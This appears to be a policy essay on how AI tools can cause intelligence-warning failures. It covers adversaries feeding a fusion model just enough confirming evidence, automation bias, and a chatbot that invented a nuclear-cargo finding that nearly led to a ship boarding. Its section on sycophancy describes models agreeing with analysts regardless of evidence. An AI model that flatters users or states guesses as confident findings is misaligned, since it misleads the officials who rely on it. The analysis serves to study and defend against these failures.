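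A deceiver also needs to supply only the evidence a fusion system requires before it accepts a story, so he doesn't have to defeat every sensor. An Allied planner wrote in 1944 that the enemy would react to a source only if at least one other confirmed it, so planners provided the confirmation. A fusion model that raises an alert when an image, an intercept and a ship track agree has a similar rule, and a rival could infer it by rehearsing against a model of its own. If the fusion model has learned to give the other sensors little weight, the rival could then leave them alone.

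Extra sensors can establish physical facts, such as whether an aircraft carrier is off the Irish coast, but they can't detect intent. Before Barbarossa, any sensor Moscow might have had would have accurately reported the German divisions on the Soviet border. Germany lied about what those divisions were for. A rival that holds large exercises every year has an innocent explanation ready for whatever the sensors detect.

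CSIS makes a similar point about Hamas's attack of October 2023. Before the attack, Israel had a copy of the plan and a report that Hamas's training matched it. More collection would have added to evidence that senior officers were already discounting. On balance, extra sensors should make it much harder to fake objects and somewhat harder to hide them, but they help far less against a rival who lets the agency see everything and misleads it about what it means.

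### The cost of suspicion

Analysts who know that signals may be false can start to reject true ones. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten cases in which valuable information fell into an enemy's hands. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true, so they judged only one case in ten correctly. Ten hand-picked historical cases can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that suspicion alone doesn't help, because planners work to make a plant plausible and nobody does the same for a real leak. Stalin, too, received dozens of clues to the German attack and apparently explained them away as Allied provocations.

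Software that detects fakes has the base-rate problem that affects all triage. Suppose that 1 in 100 incoming images is fake, and that a detector flags 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so 84% of the flagged images are genuine. If the agency discards everything flagged, it loses 495 genuine images to remove 95 fakes. The lost images may also be the most important ones, because a detector that learned what normal images look like could be more likely to flag a genuine picture of a new weapon, or of troops where there have never been any, than a routine one.

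A rival could exploit this without making a convincing forgery. Before an invasion, it might release a series of clumsy fakes that show its own army preparing to attack, and fact-checkers would expose each one. After ten fakes and no genuine picture, Laplace's rule of succession would give the eleventh picture a 1 in 12 chance of being genuine, and that picture could be the real one. No public case of this is known to have caused a surprise, but the false missile reports from Cuba had much the same effect on the CIA without anyone planning it.

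Believing false signals also causes harm. In Newsinfo's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением*, the head of Privateer, a tracking company, describes a tanker whose apparent position jumped from Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, to Iran's Kharg Island. The tanker's bank payments were frozen for 45 days over a visit to Iran that it never made. A government that made the same mistake about a warship might respond in a way that is harder to reverse.

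The sensible response to a doubtful signal is to withhold judgment and check it with another sensor, which takes time. The California disturbance happened in peacetime, close to a major port with a coast guard on hand, and ships reported it within the hour. Six days later, the minutes of the local harbour safety committee listed a GPS test only as the "likely cause".

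## Over-trust in machine output

An analyst will check a signal with another sensor only if she doubts it. She usually has little reason to doubt it, because the software is right most of the time, and she has other work to do. This becomes a problem when she trusts the software just as much in the cases where it is wrong.

### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own checking. Relying on a machine is not a bias in itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" only when people rely on language models more than the models' capabilities warrant.

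Suppose a classifier labels aircraft as friendly or hostile correctly 95% of the time, while an analyst working alone manages 85%. If their errors are independent, the classifier will be right in about 77% of the cases where they disagree. Unless the analyst can tell which labels are wrong, she does best to accept them all, and her reliance is justified even though some errors get through. Her reliance becomes automation bias if she accepts a label when the picture plainly shows a different aircraft, or when she has reason to think the 95% no longer applies, for example because snow has covered the airfield.

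Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, can look like automation bias to an observer. An analyst who expects a military exercise and accepts a machine summary that reports one may be trusting the software or her own judgement. If the summary contradicted her, automation bias would lead her to change her mind too easily, while confirmation bias would lead her to dismiss it.

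Deference to superiors is a separate problem, because the analyst defers to a person rather than to the machine. She may know that the classifier is wrong but keep quiet because her director has praised it. This is more likely when an agency is under pressure to adopt AI quickly.

Workload makes over-trust worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to limited attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about. An office that bought triage software because it was overwhelmed therefore starts with little attention to spare for checking it.

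### When no alert comes

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks that used older automated systems without AI.

For strategic warning, omitting a real threat is a more dangerous error than reporting a false one. False reports can be grave errors too, as when a mistaken report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. But before a cabinet calls up reserves in response to a report, several officials will probably ask to see the images. If a summary omits enemy armour, nobody will meet to discuss it.

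People also feel less responsible for omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. An analyst who relied on a system that raised no alert can say that she followed procedure, but she is personally accountable for a false alarm she raises herself.

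Making the software more accurate doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This can cancel out most of an improvement. Suppose a classifier gets 10 images in 100 wrong, and analysts who know this catch eight of the mistakes, leaving two. Engineers then reduce its mistakes to two in 100. If the analysts relax and catch only a tenth of those, 1.8 remain on average, almost as many as before.

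### The aircraft experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's identifying features were partly or entirely hidden.

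Participants gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

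To see how reliance on AI varied with people's background in it, the researchers measured familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after receiving advice from the algorithm.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
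|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people with no background in AI were wary of it, those with some background relied on it most, and those with the most background relied on it less. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

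The shape of the curve is more convincing than its interpretation as automation bias. The table includes both good and bad changes, and changing an answer isn't automation bias if the advice was right. The upper end of the knowledge scale also rests on very few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most had little judgement of their own to abandon. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice only 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. A trained imagery analyst would presumably be closer to the first group.

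Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

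These are laboratory results about errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something without prompting. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which earlier research suggests reduces over-reliance, so an analyst who opens a picture that is already labelled may do worse.

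### Fluent answers

Unlike a classifier's score, a language model's conclusion comes with a written explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make answers seem more credible.

Computer security is a fairly close comparison for intelligence analysis, since both involve judging what an adversary is doing from incomplete evidence. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model were better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against sophisticated attackers, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions, and their answers were less reliable. If intelligence work follows this pattern, an analyst could come to trust a tool because it handles routine summaries well, and then accept its mistake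 on a more important one.

In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. An agency could respond at little expense by making it as easy to reject a draft judgement as to accept it.

Officials appear more cautious, at least when they are told that AI was involved. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed British officials and ran a tabletop exercise with senior decision-makers. The decision-makers were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes, and they trusted its findings more when a source that didn't use AI supported them. Both are sensible rules,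 but people in an exercise about AI are already thinking about its faults, and a minister reading an ordinary summary may not know that a model wrote it.

### An assistant that agrees

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. It comes partly from training, because companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate answers higher when they match their own views.

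Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that a build-up is only an exercise. She gives a model the reports, mentions that she leans towards an exercise, and asks for its assessment. It agrees. If the model judged independently and were right 90% of the time, its agreement should raise her estimate to about 95%. But suppose it agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Then its agreement should raise her estimate to only about 73%. She would learn much more if it disagreed, which should lower her estimate to about 37%.

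The rates are invented, but they illustrate how a sycophantic model can reinforce a hypothesis without adding evidence. The analyst mistakes a better-written version of her own opinion for independent confirmation. If she then asks for supporting evidence, the model can easily supply some, because a real build-up usually contains details consistent with either reading.

Adding opposing views may not help much. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research finding that they did little to reduce existing bias among users of search tools built on language models. A more direct approach is to test whether the model keeps to a correct answer under pressure. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) does this with synthetic data that has a known correct answer, first checking whether the model reaches it. The paper argues that ordinary benchmarks measure almost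 only whether a model can reach the right answer, so an agency that picks the highest-scoring model may know little about whether it will keep to that answer under pressure.

An analyst can roughly test whether a model is just agreeing with her by giving it the same reports in two fresh sessions. In one she says she thinks they point to a military exercise, and in the other to an invasion. If the model agrees with her both times, she should ignore its opinion.

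### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and distinguished friendly ones from enemy aircraft and missiles. They write that an error in an automated aid led to a series of human and machine failures. The established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made these failures worse.

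The Patriot errors were errors of commission in real operations, and people were present who could in principle have stopped them. The case is therefore stronger evidence than any survey that human supervision can fail when it matters. But it was tactical and involved an older kind of automation, and people had very little time to decide, whereas an analyst watching a border for weeks has far more time to check the machine's output.

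It is also unclear how much the crews' psychology was to blame. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the senior officers who approved those procedures, not with an operator's automation bias. The Patriot units' reliance on automated settings at least partly fits that description. Teaching crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough if their procedures still favoured the machine.

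### Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas's attack was a strategic surprise even though Israel had built a $1.1 billion barrier on the Gaza border with radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, said their intelligence had relied on technology at the expense of people.

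The army's own findings, which it began to publish in February 2025, support part of this. The Center for Israel Education's list of them includes "overreliance on technological surveillance", underestimating Hamas and missing warning signs. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, confidence in the barrier led the army to station fewer troops along the border. Israel365 News reports that the army also blamed its dependence on early warning to prepare its defences.

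But the inquiries attributed much of the failure to mistaken assumptions. JNS reports that Israeli intelligence obtained a copy of Hamas's attack plan in 2022 but dismissed it as unrealistic. All Israel News quotes the investigation as finding a "flawed systemic mindset" that wars would begin with a gradual deterioration, not a sudden attack. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that a committee that reviewed the inquiries in November 2025 found that army units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", but that the army had not taken the necessary steps despite the warning.

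Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officials interpreted some of that intelligence. It reports that dozens of SIM cards became active in Gaza and that there were suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket forces. Officials found a plausible explanation for each of the five signs, mainly that similar things had happened before without leading to war.

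Technical collection picked up the SIM cards, but people explained the signal away, which is nearly the reverse of an error of commission. Confirmation bias explains this better than automation bias does. Deference to rank may also have contributed. IDA, an American defence research institute, writes that junior analysts and border sentries had repeatedly warned of a large attack and that their superiors ignored them.

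The case does resemble an error of omission in one respect. The army expected its sensors and intelligence services to warn it in time, so it kept fewer troops at the border, and the lack of a clear warning seemed reassuring. But that trust covered a whole institution, including its people, and not just its software. Ynetnews describes a belief that Military Intelligence "knew everything".

None of these accounts describes the attack as an AI failure. The much-quoted line that Israel's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from advanced technology came from a newspaper's military correspondent, according to DW, not from an inquiry. Nothing in the published findings shows that machine learning misled the government, so on present evidence 7 October does not count as a surprise created by AI.

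That judgement could change, because the inquiries vary in quality. The November 2025 review graded 25 of them, and Ynetnews reports that it found only nine thorough and reliable. It rated the inquiry into the army's assumptions about Hamas as partial, and the one into the night before the attack as poorly done. The account of the five explained-away signs therefore needs some caution. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that by the third anniversary of the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry.

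### Too little trust

People can also reject machine output they should accept, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

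*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that false alarms are a common cause of distrust. An analyst can learn this distrust from accurate experience. In the earlier triage example, where the threshold was set to keep the number of alerts manageable for staff, only one alert in 84 was real. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 83 times out of 84, but would miss everything the system was meant to find.

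It is unclear how common distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is probably too high. It amounts to 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but by the study's design the advice should have been correct in only about 258 of those. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, though they got 77% right in practice. Many of the supposed rejections were probably cases where a cadet had the right answer, saw that the algorithm's advice matched it, and kept it.

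Refusing to use AI is also a risk for an intelligence agency. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who don't use it may miss patterns in datasets too large for people to read, and that this could itself lead to a failure of warning. Telling analysts to trust software less would reduce automation bias but make this problem worse, so they need to know when to trust it.

### What might help

Training is the most popular remedy for over-trust. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't show that AI training reduced the cadets' automation bias. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, and they took the test three years after the public did. Their rate of automation bias was still lower than the public's after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but AI background had no measurable effect of its own in that analysis. General military training,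 or the traits of people who apply to West Point, may matter more than lessons about AI.

A short course could even lead a wary beginner to trust AI too much, if Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects what happens as people learn. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it can't establish this. An agency could check by testing analysts on a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs before and after a course.

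The content of the training also matters. Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings for decision-makers to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI, with optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings. Building trust is the right aim only if people trust the system too little. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes teaching analysts to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents. It also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it matches their expectations. In the rail-yard case, the question about training data might by itself have led someone to ask about freight covers.

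Displaying uncertainty can help if it is accurate. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. The comparison group barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, although the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions. The cadets couldn't have known that the descriptions were unrelated to accuracy. Similarly, an analyst whose screen displays 0.76 confidence for a crop map made in the wrong season couldn't know that the figure is unreliable.

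*Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which explanations of an AI's answer increased over-reliance, and another in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the original image might therefore be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) warns that seeing the AI's reasoning can also lead people to neglect what only they know. An analyst who served in the region might know that the army there never exercises during the harvest, but fail to bring it up after reading a persuasive explanation that doesn't mention it.

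Having analysts form a judgement before they see the output has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and an analyst who has written down her own estimate will at least notice when the output contradicts it. But doing this for every item would take so much time that an agency would lose most of what it gained from automation. It makes more sense for the few judgements that could change a government's decision.

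It also doesn't work in its usual form against errors of omission, because an analyst can't judge an image that triage never showed her. Before reading the daily summary, she could instead write down the signs she would expect if the neighbour were preparing to attack: more trains at night, covered wagons, field hospitals, cancelled leave. If the summary reports no armour but doesn't mention any of these signs, she has a reason to open the images herself.

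## How a false finding becomes accepted intelligence

An analyst who accepts a machine's mistake usually passes it on in a report whose readers see neither the machine's output nor the material behind it. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, such a report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN broke the story of a false intelligence report that had circulated across the US military (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Outlook India summarises how the report was produced. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The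 chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and called off the interception.

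This account rests on four people whom CNN did not name. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four said the military moved towards an interception, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. The much-repeated remark that the report "almost started a war" came from a single source. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the public evidence can't establish whether boarding would have led to a clash with China. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the account, telling The Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence. Newspapers from Singapore to Buenos Aires carried the story, but they were repeating CNN's reporting, so they do not corroborate it.

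The retellings also disagree about who combined the open and classified material. Ynet writes that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed it the mixture. The difference matters because CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A chatbot that could search classified intercepts by itself was almost certainly a government system. If the analyst pasted intercepts into a public chatbot, the analyst leaked secrets as well as making a mistake. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so a government system might have made the same error.

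Nobody has published the ship's name, the date, the real cargo or the question the analyst asked. It is also unclear what made officials look again. If a rule required someone to check the original intelligence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late. If an officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report could get through. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, but the other accounts mention only officials.

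If CNN's sources are right, this was a near miss. An analyst reading the manifest without AI might have made the same mistake, in which case AI didn't create the near miss. In 2002 American intelligence judged that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were for enriching uranium, when they were for rockets. But people had argued about those tubes for more than a year, and the final estimate recorded the Energy Department's dissent. None of the accounts of the Chinese ship mentions anyone disputing the finding before the aircraft took off.

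One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The source gave no examples, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or how far the errors spread.

### How a chatbot can invent a finding

On a common subject, the words a language model predicts as most likely are usually true, because its training text contains many accurate statements about that subject. But the training text may contain few or no examples of an abbreviated entry on a cargo list. The model can still write something that reads like an expert's answer, because it was trained on thousands of them, though part of the content will be guesswork. The model produces guesses and accurate answers by the same process, so a guess can sound just as confident.

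Training can also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers grade models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know." Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and a model tuned to do well on the test would learn to answer "I don't know" instead.

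The wording of a question can also lead to a false finding. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel tubes, have both civilian and nuclear uses. If an analyst asks which items on a manifest could serve a nuclear weapons programme, an answer that lists several may be correct, but shortening it to "the ship is carrying nuclear components" makes it false. This may or may not be what happened in 2026.

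Press accounts call the error a hallucination, but that word covers mistakes that need different checks. If the chatbot named an item that wasn't on the manifest, anyone could have caught the mistake by checking the manifest. If it misread the trade name of a real item, catching the mistake would have taken someone who knew the product. If it described a dual-use item correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, officials would have needed to know who ordered the item and why, which a manifest may not show. CNN's sources described misidentified material, which fits a misread item better than an invented one.

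### What readers of a report cannot see

Provenance tends to disappear a little at a time, through edits that each look reasonable. Here is an invented example.

| Stage | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "Tubes, alloy steel, 40 crates" | Nothing |
| Chatbot's answer | "Tubes of this type may be suitable for uranium centrifuges" | The many ordinary uses of steel tubes |
| AI-formatted report | "The vessel is assessed to be carrying centrifuge components" | The word "may", and the fact that a chatbot made the judgement |
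| Commander's briefing | "Chinese ship carrying nuclear components" | The fact that only one analyst had looked at it |

The commander can't work out what was in the manifest from the last line. He can ask how confident the analysts are, but the people in the room know only what is in the formatted report.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable. That habit was fairly sensible when a trained person had to fill in each part of the form, because she would probably have noticed if she had no sources to list. Software can fill in the form in seconds whether or not anyone has done the work, so the format is much weaker evidence that a finding is sound. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's raw answer, somebody would probably have questioned it earlier.

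Pressure for speed makes this worse. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. They also thought younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools. Nobody appears to have tested this claim about automation bias on working analysts.

### The school in Minab

A false finding can also survive because a correction fails to reach the people who need it. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, reports that 123 children were killed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead in all.

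The school building had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Officials reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

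According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN had earlier reported that American commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. This differs from the account that the warning never arrived, though both could be true of different warnings. Connecting databases would address a warning that never arrived, but not one that commanders ignored.

The role of AI is harder to establish. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the war's first 24 hours. It also cites CNN's sources, who were briefed on preliminary findings and said US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Bloomberg's sources describe a more indirect role for AI. They said Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System and some of its staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent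 intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

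No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school as a target. Palantir says that nothing indicates its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. People had entered the false information, which was several years old. On the officials' account, staff relied on the software to check the data, which Palantir says was not its responsibility. That would be an error of omission caused by over-trust, but the account comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results of an inquiry launched in March had still not been released.

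Maven may also have contributed by making such a pace possible. Without it, staff might have struck fewer targets on the first day and spent longer on each, or they might have skipped the same checks under the same orders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined so much as a career over two decades that he could barely find people to do it in 2017.

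After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. If that is right, an AI system connected to the 2019 note and set to look for contradictions might have helped prevent the strike.

Minab shows how long a finding can stay accepted after someone in the same government has recorded evidence against it. Minab was a targeting error, not a failure of warning, so it doesn't count as a strategic surprise created by AI.

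Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, cited both cases in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the evidence, and for investigators to find out whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. All three senators hold senior posts on committees that oversee defence or intelligence, but their letter relies on "public reports", so it doesn't independently confirm either case. As members of the minority party, they can request an investigation but can't compel one. By early October 2026 there was no public sign that an inspector general had opened a review in response.

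### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when a claim passes through several channels and then appears to confirm itself. Nothing suggests that this happened with the Chinese ship, but it could have. Suppose nobody had checked the report, and an allied navy had added the ship to its watch list because of it. A company that scores ships for risk sees the listing and raises the ship's score. A week later, a second analyst asks a chatbot whether anything supports the original report. The chatbot finds the watch list and the risk score and cites them as two further sources of concern about the ship, although both trace back to the first chatbot's mistake.

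Even before AI, one false report could look like several independent ones, because newspapers and friendly intelligence services repeated it without revealing their sources to one another. Language models make the repetition harder to notice because they reword what they repeat. An analyst who finds the same odd phrase in three reports may suspect a common origin, but three summaries by language models may share no phrases. A tool that searches an agency's own reports can also return a machine-written summary from the previous month as if it were new evidence.

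The KGB drove such a loop through its own demands in the 1980s with RYAN, a programme named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the agency's head, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of it. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), Benjamin Fischer's study for the CIA, describes the signs that officers in Western capitals had to watch for, such as late-night activity at government buildings and blood drives.

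Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The officers left their doubts out of the reports, and Moscow became more alarmed and asked for more.

Such a programme will almost always find something worrying, even when nothing is happening. Suppose ten KGB stations each watch 20 signs, and each sign has a 5% chance of looking unusual in a given peacetime week. Moscow will receive about ten worrying reports a week. If the stations report only what looks unusual, officials in Moscow never see the roughly 190 signs that looked normal.

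RYAN also used a computer model. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, the model weighed some 40,000 factors to compare Soviet power with American power. Its results could only be as good as the data and weights Soviet officials gave it.

How dangerous this became is disputed. In November 1983 NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer, that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. An American estimate of 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent attack, but the board's review six years later found that estimate overconfident. RYAN was at most a near miss, but it is a fairly close parallel to AI-assisted warning. An agency that asks a language model every morning for signs of a particular attack, and stores the answers where the model can find them the next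 day, has rebuilt much of RYAN's loop. Unlike RYAN, this loop has no KGB officers whom a later inquiry could ask what they had really thought.

### Three sources or one

Repetition does so much damage because independent agreement really is strong evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, which is odds of 1 to 99. A source reports that it is. The strength of that report depends on its likelihood ratio:

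likelihood ratio = P(report | components aboard) / P(report | no components aboard)

If the source would make such a report 80% of the time when the components were there and 4% of the time when they weren't, the ratio is 20. The official multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 99 by 20, which gives 20 to 99, or about 17%. She multiplies by 20 again for each further source if the sources are independent.

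| What she has | Combined ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 20 | 17% |
| Two independent sources | 400 | 80% |
| Three independent sources | 8,000 | 99% |
| Three reports that all repeat one source | 20 | 17% |

Boarding the ship might be reasonable if three independent sources said the components were aboard, but if all three reports repeat one error, the claim is probably false, because the second and third would have appeared whether or not it was true. The official may not be able to tell which case she faces, since she has three reports either way. Asking the reporters how confident they are won't help, because each may honestly believe what he read.

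American agencies made this mistake over Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, they had about 100 reports from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The reports came from his repeated conversations with German intelligence, which controlled access to him. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all of the American information about the laboratories came from this one man, who had made it up.

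### When several models agree

An agency might try to catch a chatbot's errors by asking models from other companies the same question. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A correlated error is a mistake that several systems or sources make for the same reason, such as sharing the same training text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated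 errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

That last finding is awkward for an intelligence agency, which would naturally choose the most accurate models for its second and third opinions. Those models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make are more likely to be shared among them.

The 60% figure doesn't prove that shared training caused the errors. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong often choose the same one. The cause makes little difference, though, to an official who counts the models as separate sources. These are also laboratory results from models older than those of late 2026. A multiple-choice test limits the possible errors. A chatbot describing a ship's cargo can be wrong in many more ways, so two models might make the same error less often. But they might do so more often if an agency gives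 both the same misleading document.

A rough calculation shows that agreement among three sources is much weaker evidence when their errors are partly dependent. Suppose the official's three sources are replaced with three models, each of which wrongly reports nuclear components 4% of the time. When the first model is wrong, each of the others has a 50% chance of also being wrong, and a model that is also wrong gives the same false answer 60% of the time. Each therefore repeats the first model's error 30% of the time, and the chance that all three wrongly report components is 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.36%. If the components are really there, all three independently report them 51% of the time. The combined ratio is about 142, instead of 8,000 if the errors were independent, and the official should be 59% confident in the claim, not 99%.

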